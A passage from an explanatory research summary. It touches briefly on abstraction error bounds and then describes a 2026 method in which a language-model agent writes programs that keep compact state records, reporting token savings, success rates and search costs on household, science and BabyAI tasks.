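The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving its simplified problem, and the abstraction error measures what the simplification leaves out. If the abstraction error is 0.02 and γ is 0.9, the bound stays at 0.2 or more however long the agent works on the simplified problem. Rosas therefore starts with coarse states and refines them once the learning error is as small as the abstraction error. In small test problems, this gave nearly optimal results with heavily compressed states. But the most suitable measure of abstraction error often takes a great deal of computation, so the method uses an average that is easier to compute.

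### Compact states for language-model agents

Agents built on large language models usually receive their whole history as text at every step, so each decision takes more computation than the one before. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) replaces the history with a short record. A Python program updates the record from its previous contents, the last action and the new observation, the same form of update a recurrent network uses.

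The language model that acts as the agent also writes and revises the programs. The search tests each program by having the agent act with it, and accepts the program only if the agent's success stays within 10% of what it achieves with the full history. Among accepted programs, the search ranks those with shorter records higher. The researchers tested the resulting programs on ten families of household and science tasks, and the table shows five of them. Length is measured in tokens, the pieces of words that a language model processes, and success rates are averages over three runs.

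| Task family | Tokens per decision, full history | Tokens per decision, compact record | Success, full history | Success, compact record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and place an object | 281 | 82 | 99% | 96% |
| Heat and place an object | 555 | 172 | 78% | 85% |
| Place two objects | 430 | 402 | 92% | 89% |
| Classify living things | 395 | 169 | 44% | 46% |
| Experiment with forces | 394 | 412 | 64% | 69% |

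Over all ten families, success was 81.9% with the compact records and 80.2% with the full history. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.8 to +5.3 points, so a small loss from using the compact records is possible. Keeping only the most recent steps, with about as many tokens as the compact records, lowered success to 71.9%, so the record's content matters as well as its length.

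In the two families where the records saved little, the program stored only the last 40 steps. In the other families, it kept variables such as the agent's location, the places it had searched and the condition of objects. Many of these are variables of the true state, even though the search rewarded only success and brevity. When Chittepu and colleagues hid the entries showing which objects were already clean, success on a cleaning task fell from 73% to 4% because the agent kept cleaning the same object. Hiding the goal made no measurable difference because the agent's instructions already contained it, so the records were not quite minimal.

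The savings grow with the length of the task. In BabyAI, a grid world with episodes of up to 576 steps, the full history grew by 48.5 tokens per step, while the compact record stayed at about 250 tokens. The average input fell by 95%, from 3,967 tokens to 218, with no statistically significant change in success over 50 test episodes. Updating the record also takes little compute because it requires no language model, unlike methods that use one to summarise the history.

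The search itself uses many tokens and episodes. For the ten families, writing and reviewing programs took 17.7 million tokens, and testing them took 5,948 episodes. For BabyAI, it took 8.6 million tokens and 324 episodes. A BabyAI episode uses about 1.89 million input tokens with the full history and 66,000 with the record, so using the record saves more than 8.6 million tokens within five episodes. If each of the 324 test episodes also used 66,000 tokens, which is probably too low, it would take 17 episodes to save as many tokens as the whole search used. On the task of finding and placing an object, the saving is only 199 tokens per decision, so it takes about 10,000 decisions to save the 2 million tokens used for writing and reviewing its programs, even without counting the 768 test episodes.
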